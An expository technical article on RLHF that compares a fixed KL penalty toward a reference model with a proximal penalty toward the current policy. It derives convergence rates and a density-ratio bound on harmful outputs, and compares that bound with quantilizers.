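# Keeping a fixed regularization target while using a moving proximal center

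## What does a KL penalty do, and why use two of them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to give answers people prefer. Developers first fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to human comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Most versions subtract a penalty, usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, that grows as the language model moves away from some other model. Some methods apply two such penalties at once, one for distance from the original model, which never changes, and one for distance from a recent copy of the model in training, which is replaced after every update.

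### Responses, rewards and KL divergence

Given a prompt, a language model assigns probabilities to tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so we can treat the model as a distribution $\pi(y)$ over responses $y$, called a policy in reinforcement learning. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the original model, frozen before training. The reward $r(y)$ assigns a number to each response. All of these also depend on the prompt, which the formulas below omit.

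Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that when training uses reward alone, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it over several that tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A KL penalty for moving away from the reference model prevents this collapse.

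The KL divergence of one distribution from another is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, taken over samples from the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \rho) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a trained model gives each 0.5. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two models gives 0.37, so the order matters. The order used here most heavily penalizes a trained model that often gives responses the reference model would rarely give.

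A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so trainers sample responses from the model in training, compute each one's log-probability under both models, and average the differences (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) allowed a KL divergence of 10 nats when they trained a model to continue stories in a happier tone. At that setting, the trained model's continuations were, by geometric average, about 22,000 times more likely under the trained model than under the original. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so this is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

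### The fixed-anchor objective and its optimum

The fixed-anchor objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Its optimum has a closed form. Multiply each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescale so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

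To see why, rearrange the definition of $\pi_\beta$ to get $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\beta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$ and put this into $J$. The reference terms cancel, and what remains is

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives the same identity as a lemma. The identity also shows that a policy's objective value is below the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy $\pi_\beta$. Korbak and colleagues read the formula for $\pi_\beta$ as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence.

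In the two-response case, suppose A has a reward of 0, B has a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.455, so $\exp(1/\beta)$ is 9. The weights are then $0.9 \times 1$ for A and $0.1 \times 9$ for B, so the optimum is the even split used above. It scores $0.5 - 0.455 \times 0.51$, about 0.27. The reference model scores 0.1, and a policy that always answers B scores slightly below zero because the penalty for its KL divergence of 2.3 nats exceeds its reward. Raising $\beta$ to 1 would reduce B's probability at the optimum to 23%.

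These optima have a second property, which is the main reason to care about the exact form. Write $K$ for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$ and take any rival policy $\pi$ whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $K$. Since $\pi_\beta$ maximizes $J$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] - \beta\big(K - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r].$$

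No policy within the same KL distance $K$ of the reference model earns more reward than $\pi_\beta$. As $\beta$ falls from very large values toward zero, $K$ rises continuously from zero to the distance at which the policy produces only the best responses, so the family $\pi_\beta$ traces out the whole frontier of reward against KL. Choosing $\beta$ is therefore equivalent to choosing a KL budget. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target and used a controller that raised $\beta$ when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below.

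*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that each frontier policy is unique and illustrates this with three outcomes that have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under the reference model. The distributions at a KL divergence of 0.11 from the reference model form a closed curve around it, and distributions with equal expected reward lie on straight lines. The best policy is the point where the highest-reward line that reaches the curve touches it, here about 0.39, 0.16 and 0.45. The paper also proves that any policy within the KL budget whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the frontier reward has a KL divergence of at most $\epsilon/\beta$ from the frontier policy.

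The frontier describes ideal optimization of a given reward, but in practice optimization can fall short and the reward can be wrong. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a known classifier as the reward, which let them estimate the true optimum. After two million sampled continuations, their trained policies still fell well short of it, though more training closed most of the gap. Errors in the reward are harder to fix with training. A reward model only approximates what people want, and Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that as a policy moves along the frontier for the approximate reward, the true reward can rise to a peak and then fall. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit KL penalty achieved a higher approximate reward at a given KL but no higher true reward, and in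 which stopping training early at a KL threshold did about as well. On that evidence, the protection comes from limiting how far the policy departs, and reaching the frontier is an added benefit whose value depends on the reward model.

### Two jobs for one formula

The penalty in the fixed-anchor objective determines where training should end. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for using it. It keeps some variety in the responses, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task, because the human raters judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

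A KL penalty can also limit how far each update moves the policy, and for that purpose it need not be measured from the reference model. A trainer estimates from a batch of samples which changes to the policy would raise the reward. The estimate is noisy and holds only near the policy for which it was made. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO, which makes several passes over each batch. They reported that doing this without any limit often led to "destructively large policy updates", and they compared two limits. One, clipping, removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probabilities outside a narrow band. The other is a KL penalty measured from the policy before the update. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, training with no limit averaged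 −0.39 because of a very low score on one task. The best clipping setting averaged 0.82, and the KL penalties averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. These were small networks doing tasks very different from language modeling, but the gap between some limit and none is too wide to be explained by tuning.

*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) separates two functions of the old policy in PPO. It corrects for the fact that the samples came from a different policy, and it limits how fast the policy changes. Only the correction requires the policy that drew the samples. Any recent policy can serve for the limit, so the usual explanation, that an update should not stray far from the policy that drew the samples, is slightly wrong. In tests on deliberately stale data from video-game environments, using separate policies for the two functions maintained performance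 until the data was around eight rounds old. With a single policy in both roles, even slight staleness hurt performance. A proximal center therefore needs to be recent, and a reference model stops being recent as training goes on.

The literature often confuses the purposes of the two penalties because their formulas differ only in a subscript. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, calls the penalty toward the reference model a "trust-region penalty", a term that in reinforcement learning normally refers to a limit on a single update. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. In that paper, the reference penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking (high scores for bad answers), and the limit around the current policy is meant to keep optimization stable.

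### Three schemes

The policy after $t$ updates, $\pi_t$, is the proximal center for the next update. The proximal term has weight $1/\eta$, so a larger $\eta$ permits larger steps.

| Scheme | What training maximizes over $\pi$ | What it penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty only | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Total departure from the reference model |
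| Proximal penalty only | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_t)$ | Movement in one update |
| Both | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_t)$ | Total departure and movement in one update |

The first row is a single problem with a single answer, while the other two define a sequence of problems because $\pi_t$ changes after each update. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) gives the second row as a common PPO-style objective, but with the advantage (reward minus the average reward for that prompt) in place of the reward. This substitution doesn't change the best policy. Schulman and colleagues wrote their penalty with the old policy first, but the two orders give nearly the same penalty for small steps. In the third row, the proximal center's share of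 the total penalty weight is $\lambda = 1/(1+\beta\eta)$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 5$, the proximal center gets 80% of the weight and the reference model gets 20%.

Several methods use both. Magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm for games, penalizes distance from a fixed policy, called the magnet, in each proximal step. Nash-MD, which trains a language model on pairwise preferences instead of a score, takes each proximal step from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference model. INPO, a later method for the same preference game, turns the two-penalty update into a loss on pairs of responses. RLHF with PPO has combined a reference penalty in the reward with a limit on each update since the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. The original form of GRPO, a PPO variant without a learned value model, does much the same. The dual-KL objective of He and colleagues writes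 both parts as explicit KL penalties, with one coefficient for their total weight and another for how that weight is split between them.

### What a trusted reference model is worth

Suppose that a developer has tested the reference model at length and knows how rarely it produces, say, instructions for a weapon. Those tests tell the developer something about the trained model only if the two remain close. The fixed penalty secures this directly. The reference model pays no penalty under the fixed-anchor objective, and the optimum does at least as well, so

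$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total departure is at most $1/\beta$, however long training lasts and however badly the reward model errs. A limit on each update does not bound the total. The first update in one of the PPO robotics runs moved the policy by only about 0.02 nats, but small steps like this can add up to any distance.

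Not all developers want this assurance. Lambert's book describes the reference penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026, but Lambert reports in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that recent recipes for training tool-using agents leave it out. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi K2 and K3 recipes have no reference policy at all. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set $\beta$ to zero. Such recipes still limit drift from the policy that generates the samples, which puts them close to the second row of the table. Lambert's explanation is that automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, are much harder to over-optimize than a learned reward model,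 and that in long sessions with tools, drift from the sampling policy is the first problem to appear. This is a reasonable case for dropping the fixed penalty where the reward is reliable, but it does not help a developer whose confidence rests on the reference model.

The third row looks like the natural choice for that developer, since it keeps the fixed target and still steadies the updates. But the bound and the frontier property above were stated for the first row, and the proximal term changes the objective at every step. Does the guarantee still hold with that term added, both at the end of training and for each policy along the way? And how much does the second penalty reduce the reward or increase the number of updates, compared with optimizing the fixed-anchor objective alone?

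## Where does training with both penalties end up?

If the reward never changes and every update finds the exact maximum, training with both penalties converges to the fixed-anchor optimum $\pi_\beta$, however strong the proximal term is. Real training meets neither condition, but assuming both gives an exact formula for the policy after any number of updates.

### One update

Each update maximizes expected reward minus the two penalties, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_t)$. These combine into one, because both contain $\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ and differ only in the log-probabilities they subtract from it. With $\lambda = 1/(1+\beta\eta)$, the proximal center's share of the total weight, their sum is

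$$\Big(\beta + \frac{1}{\eta}\Big) \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[\log \pi(y) - (1-\lambda)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \lambda\log\pi_t(y)\Big].$$

Apart from a constant, this is a single KL penalty with weight $\beta + 1/\eta$, measured from the geometric mixture $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_t^{\lambda}$. The update is therefore a fixed-anchor problem with the mixture in place of the reference model, and the same closed form solves it. Since $1/(\beta + 1/\eta) = \eta\lambda$,

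$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_t(y)^{\lambda}\,e^{\eta\lambda r(y)}.$$

*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) gives this formula for magnetic mirror descent, and He and colleagues give it for language models. He and colleagues accurately describe the mixture as a reference that gradually moves closer to the optimal policy. The end point of training stays fixed, though their description could suggest that it moves too.

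### Many updates

Write $\ell_t(y) = \log\big(\pi_t(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ for the log-ratio between the current policy and the reference model. Dividing the update by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, taking logarithms and using $\eta\lambda = (1-\lambda)/\beta$ gives

$$\ell_{t+1}(y) = \lambda\,\ell_t(y) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{r(y)}{\beta} + c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the same for every response and only makes the probabilities sum to one. Up to such a constant, $r/\beta$ is the log-ratio of the fixed-anchor optimum. Each update thus keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of the current log-ratio and takes the remaining $1-\lambda$ from the optimum's.

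Training starts at the reference model, so $\ell_0 = 0$. The log-ratio is $(1-\lambda)\,r/\beta$ after one update and $(1-\lambda)(1+\lambda)\,r/\beta = (1-\lambda^2)\,r/\beta$ after two, again up to constants. After $t$ updates,

$$\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big((1-\lambda^t)\,\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Because $\lambda$ is below 1, $\lambda^t$ shrinks to zero and the policy converges to $\pi_\beta$. The step size $\eta$ enters only through $\lambda$, so it affects how fast the policy converges but not which policy it converges to. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent comes within 1% of its final value after 7 updates if $\eta$ is 11.1, after 44 if $\eta$ is 1.11, and after 417 if $\eta$ is 0.111.

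The starting point doesn't matter in the long run either. If training starts from another policy, such as a checkpoint from an earlier run, that policy's log-ratio has weight $\lambda^t$, which fades. The starting policy only has to give some probability to every response the reference model can produce.

The step size may also vary. *A connection between Tempering and Entropic Mirror Descent* (Chopin, Crucinio and Korba, 2023) studies the same recursion as a way to sample from a difficult distribution. Every distribution on the path is a geometric mixture of the start and the target. In the notation used here, the weight remaining on the start is the product of the factors $1/(1+\beta\eta_k)$ over all updates so far. That weight goes to zero only if the step sizes add up to infinity. If a developer starts at $\beta\eta = 1/9$ and halves $\eta$ after every update, training never gets more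 than about 19% of the way to $r/\beta$. So "whatever $\eta$ is" holds for any constant step size, but for a shrinking one only if it shrinks slowly enough.

Now remove the fixed penalty by setting $\beta = 0$. Then $\lambda$ is 1, and each update keeps the whole log-ratio and adds $\eta r$ to it. These are chained updates, which penalize only the distance from the previous policy, and after $t$ of them

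$$\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\eta r(y)}.$$

The exponent grows without limit. The reference model is now just the starting point for training, and in the end only the highest-scoring responses keep any probability.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. Let $\beta = 0.1$ and $1/\eta = 0.9$, so $\lambda = 0.9$. The multiplier in the table is the coefficient of the reward in the exponent, which is $(1-\lambda^t)/\beta$ with both penalties and $t\eta$ for chained updates with the same $\eta$.

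| Updates | Multiplier, both penalties | Probabilities of A, B, C | Multiplier, chained | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.900, 0.099, 0.001 | 0 | 0.900, 0.099, 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.844, 0.153, 0.003 | 1.11 | 0.837, 0.160, 0.003 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 0.521, 0.444, 0.035 | 5.56 | 0.327, 0.579, 0.094 |
| 9 | 6.13 | 0.259, 0.609, 0.132 | 10.00 | 0.024, 0.391, 0.586 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 0.217, 0.620, 0.163 | 11.11 | 0.010, 0.274, 0.716 |
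| 20 | 8.78 | 0.058, 0.518, 0.423 | 22.22 | 0.000, 0.001, 0.999 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 0.025, 0.396, 0.579 | 55.56 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 |
| Limit | 10.00 | 0.024, 0.391, 0.586 | no limit | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 |

With both penalties, the policy after ten updates is still quite different from the policy it is approaching. B is the most likely, at 0.62, but its probability peaks at about the eleventh update and then falls to 0.39 as C overtakes it. The log-ratios move steadily toward their final values, but the probabilities can rise and then fall. Even so, after ten updates the fixed-anchor objective has risen from 0.05 to 0.31. Its maximum is 0.36, so training has made about 82% of the possible gain.

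After nine chained updates, the policy is exactly the fixed-anchor optimum. Chained updates follow the same path as the run with both penalties, and their multiplier reaches $1/\beta$ after $1/(\beta\eta)$ updates, which here is nine. A developer who stopped there would have the optimum, while the run with both penalties would still be well short of it. This fits the experiments cited in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, in which stopping early did about as well as an explicit penalty. But nothing in the chained updates makes them stop at the optimum, and any further training moves the policy farther from the reference model. By the twentieth update the policy answers C 99.9% of the time, its KL divergence from the reference model has risen from 4.2 nats at the optimum to 6.9, and the objective has fallen back to 0.31.

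### Composite mirror descent

The idea of moving the center while keeping the regularizer fixed is older than RLHF. Mirror descent, a standard optimization method, replaces a loss with its tangent at the current point and adds a penalty for moving away from that point. It measures the distance with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent. If the convex function is the negative entropy, $\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, the Bregman divergence is the KL divergence.

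Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2010), in *Composite Objective Mirror Descent*, considered losses with two parts, $f_t + R$, where $f_t$ changes from round to round and the regularizer $R$ stays constant. Their update takes the tangent of $f_t$ only:

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \;\; \eta\,\langle f_t'(w_t), w\rangle + \eta R(w) + B(w, w_t).$$

They left $R$ whole to preserve a useful property of penalties on the absolute values of a model's weights, which normally set many weights to exactly zero and so make the model smaller. Ordinary mirror descent loses this property because it replaces the penalty with its tangent. Their update becomes the two-penalty update when $f_t$ is minus the expected reward, $R$ is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $B$ is the KL divergence from $\pi_t$, after dividing by $\eta$.

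Leaving $R$ whole matters for KL penalties too. If the trainer took the tangent of the fixed penalty as well, the recursion would become

$$\ell_{t+1}(y) = (1-\beta\eta)\,\ell_t(y) + \eta\,r(y) + c_t.$$

The only fixed point is still $r/\beta$. But the policy overshoots it when $\beta\eta$ exceeds 1, and moves further away with each update when $\beta\eta$ exceeds 2. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 25$, the error changes sign and grows by half at every update. With the same values, the update that uses the full penalty multiplies the error by $1/3.5$, or about 0.29, and converges quickly.

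Sokota and colleagues prove that an update with step $\eta$ and the whole penalty is identical to an update with step $\eta/(1+\beta\eta)$ and the penalty's tangent. This smaller step is always below $1/\beta$, so keeping the whole penalty limits the effective step size and prevents overshooting.

### Why the rate is geometric

The explicit solution shows that the error in the log-ratio shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ per update. A more general argument, based on the curvature of the objective, gives the same factor without solving the recursion and also applies to problems with no closed form.

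A strongly convex function curves upward at least as much as some parabola. Lu, Freund and Nesterov (2016), in *Relatively-Smooth Convex Optimization by First-Order Methods, and Applications*, replace the parabola with a function $h$ chosen to suit the problem. They call $f$ $\mu$-strongly convex relative to $h$ if $f$ always rises above its tangents by at least $\mu$ times as much as $h$ rises above its own. In terms of the two functions' Bregman divergences,

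$$D_f(y, x) \;\ge\; \mu\,D_h(y, x).$$

An equivalent condition is that $f - \mu h$ is convex.

Let $h$ be the negative entropy and let $f$ be minus the fixed-anchor objective, which training minimizes. Expanding the KL divergence shows that $f$ equals $\beta h$ plus terms linear in $\pi$. So $f - \beta h$ is linear, hence convex, and $f$ is $\beta$-strongly convex relative to $h$ for any reward. The curvature of $f$ varies too much between directions for an ordinary parabola to fit well. In the worked example, the curvature at the reference model is about $1.1\beta$ in the direction of A and $1000\beta$ in the direction of C, because it is inversely proportional to the response's probability. An ordinary gradient method would need steps small enough for C, which would make progress on A very slow. Measuring distance by KL divergence avoids this problem because its curvature varies with the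 response's probability in the same way.

To get the rate, call the quantity that one update minimizes $G(\pi) = -J(\pi) + \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_t)$. The proximal term adds its own curvature, so $G$ at any policy exceeds its minimum by exactly $\beta + 1/\eta$ times that policy's KL divergence from $\pi_{t+1}$. Applying this to $\pi_\beta$ gives

$$\Big(\beta+\frac{1}{\eta}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \Vert \pi_{t+1}) = \big[J(\pi_{t+1}) - J(\pi_\beta)\big] + \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \Vert \pi_t) - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \Vert \pi_t).$$

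The bracket cannot be positive, because $\pi_\beta$ maximizes $J$, and the last term only subtracts. Dropping both leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\Vert\, \pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\Vert\, \pi_t).$$

Without the fixed penalty, $\beta$ would be zero and $\lambda$ would be 1, so the argument would not guarantee any progress. *Constrained Optimization via Constraint-Induced Geometry* (2025) proves the same inequality for any function that is strongly convex relative to $h$, with the factor $1/(1+\eta\mu)$. Sokota and colleagues also obtain this factor in games, where there is no single objective.

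The bound is loose. In the worked example, the divergence starts at 4.18 nats. After ten updates, the bound is 1.46 nats and the actual divergence is 0.52. Near the optimum, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the exponent, so each update multiplies it by about $\lambda^2$, or 0.81 in this case.

### Why take more than one step?

In the worked example, setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the proximal term, and the first update reaches the optimum of 0.024, 0.391 and 0.586. When the reward is known and the optimization is exact, the proximal term only delays the result. Any reason to use it must come from limited samples, an adapting opponent, or noise.

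A trainer learns only from sampled responses. The reference model produces C once in a thousand samples, so a batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. When C appears once, reweighting the batch to represent $\pi_\beta$ gives that sample a weight of 586, against 0.03 for each A. The effective sample size, roughly the number of unweighted samples that would be as informative, drops from 1,000 to about 3. In the run with both penalties, each move from one policy to the next preserves at least 96% of the effective sample size, and C becomes common enough to learn from along the way.

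Chopin and colleagues justify small steps on these grounds. They recommend choosing the steps so that successive distributions are equally far apart, and note that practitioners commonly let the effective sample size fall by half at each step. By that standard, the steps in the example are much smaller than they need to be. They also note that the number of steps grows with the square root of the number of independent components in the distribution. Tokens in a response aren't independent, so for language models this only suggests that longer responses call for smaller steps.

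An adapting opponent creates another difficulty, because each player's reward depends on the other's policy. If both players jump to their best replies, each has replied to a policy the other no longer uses. So Sokota and colleagues' convergence theorem for games requires $\eta$ to be at most $\beta/L^2$, where $L$ measures how strongly the payoffs respond to changes in the policies. With a fixed reward, $L$ is zero, so this limit on $\eta$ disappears.

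Noise is the most general reason. Suppose the trainer has only an estimate $\hat r_i$ of the reward at update $i$, and the estimate is different each time. The recursion then gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}(1-\lambda)\,\lambda^{\,t-1-i}\,\hat r_i(y) + \text{constant},$$

so the policy responds to a moving average of the estimates, with the most weight on recent ones. If one batch overrates C by 0.2, training without the proximal term multiplies the odds of C by $e^2$, or 7.4. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the same mistake multiplies them by 1.22, and its effect on the log-odds then fades by 10% per update. If the errors are independent, the long-run average has a standard deviation only 23% as large as that of a single estimate.

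In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) identified this averaging in approximate value iteration, a reinforcement learning method in which an agent repeatedly re-estimates its q-values (the total future reward to expect from each action). They showed that a KL penalty toward the previous policy implicitly averages the successive estimates. The resulting performance bound grows linearly with the time horizon, while earlier bounds grew with its square.

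Their analysis also covers a KL penalty combined with an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. This is the two-penalty scheme, because an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$ equals a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ toward the uniform distribution, apart from a constant. The moving average above applies, with q-values in place of the reward estimates. With the KL penalty alone, the agent adds up its past estimates with equal weight, and the total can grow without limit, as in chained updates. Adding the entropy bonus makes old estimates fade, which keeps the total bounded.

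In tasks with many steps, a designer must also decide which future penalties to include in the q-values. Vieillard and colleagues include both the entropy and proximal penalties. *StaQ* (2025), which extends this kind of analysis to policy iteration, includes only the entropy penalty. With exact updates, the two choices lead to the same limit, because the proximal penalty is zero once the policy stops changing.

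Weighting all the estimates equally while keeping the fixed penalty requires a proximal term that strengthens over time, with $1/\eta_t = \beta t$. Duchi and colleagues use this schedule to show that, when the regularizer is relatively strongly convex, the total excess loss over the best fixed choice grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, compared with the square root in their general bound. On a fixed reward, however, the schedule takes 99 updates to bring the exponent within 1% of its final value, compared with 44 in the example.

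Averaging removes only errors that differ from one update to the next. In RLHF, much of the error comes from the reward model, which overrates the same responses every time. Averaging leaves this error intact, so training converges to the fixed-anchor optimum for the wrong reward. A stronger proximal term only delays the damage, but a larger $\beta$ reduces it by keeping the final policy closer to the reference model.

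## Does the guarantee of a fixed-anchor objective hold at every step?

If training starts at the reference model and finds the exact maximum at each update, every policy along the way satisfies the same limit as the fixed-anchor optimum. No response becomes more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, where $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. With this density-ratio bound, a test result for the reference model also limits every later checkpoint. The bound still holds if the rewards change between updates, but it is of little use when rewards can be enormous or when the reference model already misbehaves.

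### The density-ratio bound

The fixed-anchor optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$. Since $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, it is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$, so

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \le e^{(r(y) - r_{\min})/\beta} \le e^{R/\beta}.$$

Now let $c(y)$ be any cost that is never negative, whether or not the reward reflects it. Multiplying by $c$ and summing over responses gives

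$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[c] \le e^{R/\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

If $c$ is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for the rest, this limits the probability of a harmful response. The limit doesn't depend on the reward being right, so it holds even if the reward model gives every harmful response its top score.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the factor is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, 148 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$. Suppose a developer wants harmful responses from the trained model to be rarer than one in 1,000. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model's rate has to be below one in 22 million, and the developer would need about 66 million samples with no harmful responses to establish that with 95% confidence. At $\beta = 0.5$, about 22,000 would be enough. The guarantee is therefore mostly theoretical unless $\beta$ is large.

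The bound is often loose. In the worked example, where $\beta$ is 0.1, response C becomes 586 times more likely, because C accounts for more than half of $Z$. A developer who knows the reference model's average reward can tighten the bound by replacing $R$ with the gap between the highest reward and that average. This works because an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. If the average reward is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound at $\beta = 0.1$ drops from 22,000 to 55.

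The bound applies to each prompt separately, so it also applies to any mix of prompts on which the developer tested the reference model. Users who search for prompts that produce harm will change that mix.

A large factor also makes learning harder, because a response that ends up thousands of times more likely may rarely appear in early samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the inefficiency of the standard iterative method for preference games can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, because the policy updates alone may explore too little.

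### Comparison with quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to get a bound of this kind. A quantilizer ranks the actions of some base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, such as the best 10% when $q = 0.1$. Each action in that fraction becomes $1/q$ times likelier and the rest get probability zero, so the expected value of any non-negative cost is at most $1/q$ times its value under the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution.

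The fixed-anchor optimum at $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ has the same worst-case factor as a quantilizer that samples from the top 0.0045%. Few people would call that cautious, although 0.1 is an ordinary value for $\beta$.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no strategy can offer a better cost guarantee than a quantilizer with the same density ratio. If a strategy makes some action $F$ times likelier than the base distribution does, and only that action is costly, the expected cost is $F$ times higher. The largest density ratio is therefore the worst-case multiplier for an unknown cost, including for KL-penalized policies. Among all policies whose ratio never exceeds $1/q$, the quantilizer earns the most reward.

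The fixed-anchor optimum earns the most reward for a given KL divergence, though its results can be close to a quantilizer's. In the worked example, a quantilizer with the same largest factor, 586, gives C a probability of 0.586 and B the remaining 0.414. It earns a reward of 0.793, compared with 0.781 for the fixed-anchor optimum, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 4.32 nats, compared with 4.18. More importantly, a quantilizer's largest factor depends only on $q$, while the fixed-anchor optimum's depends on the range of rewards, which the developer may not control.

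Carey also warns that methods that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and imitation score have no such guarantee, since all the cost may come from that action. The warning does not apply to the fixed-anchor objective, because the $\log\pi(y)$ term in its KL penalty keeps the policy spread out. Without that term, the best policy would always give the response with the highest $r + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, however rare that response was under the reference model.

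Both designs need the cost to be non-negative. Suppose that 1% of the time the base distribution takes an action with a hidden benefit of 1,000, and another 1% of the time it takes one with a hidden harm of 1,000. Its average hidden effect is zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer could drop the beneficial action and take the harmful one 10% of the time, for an average loss of 100. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post on the same theory, concludes that when hidden effects can be unboundedly good or bad, only imitating the base distribution keeps a guarantee.

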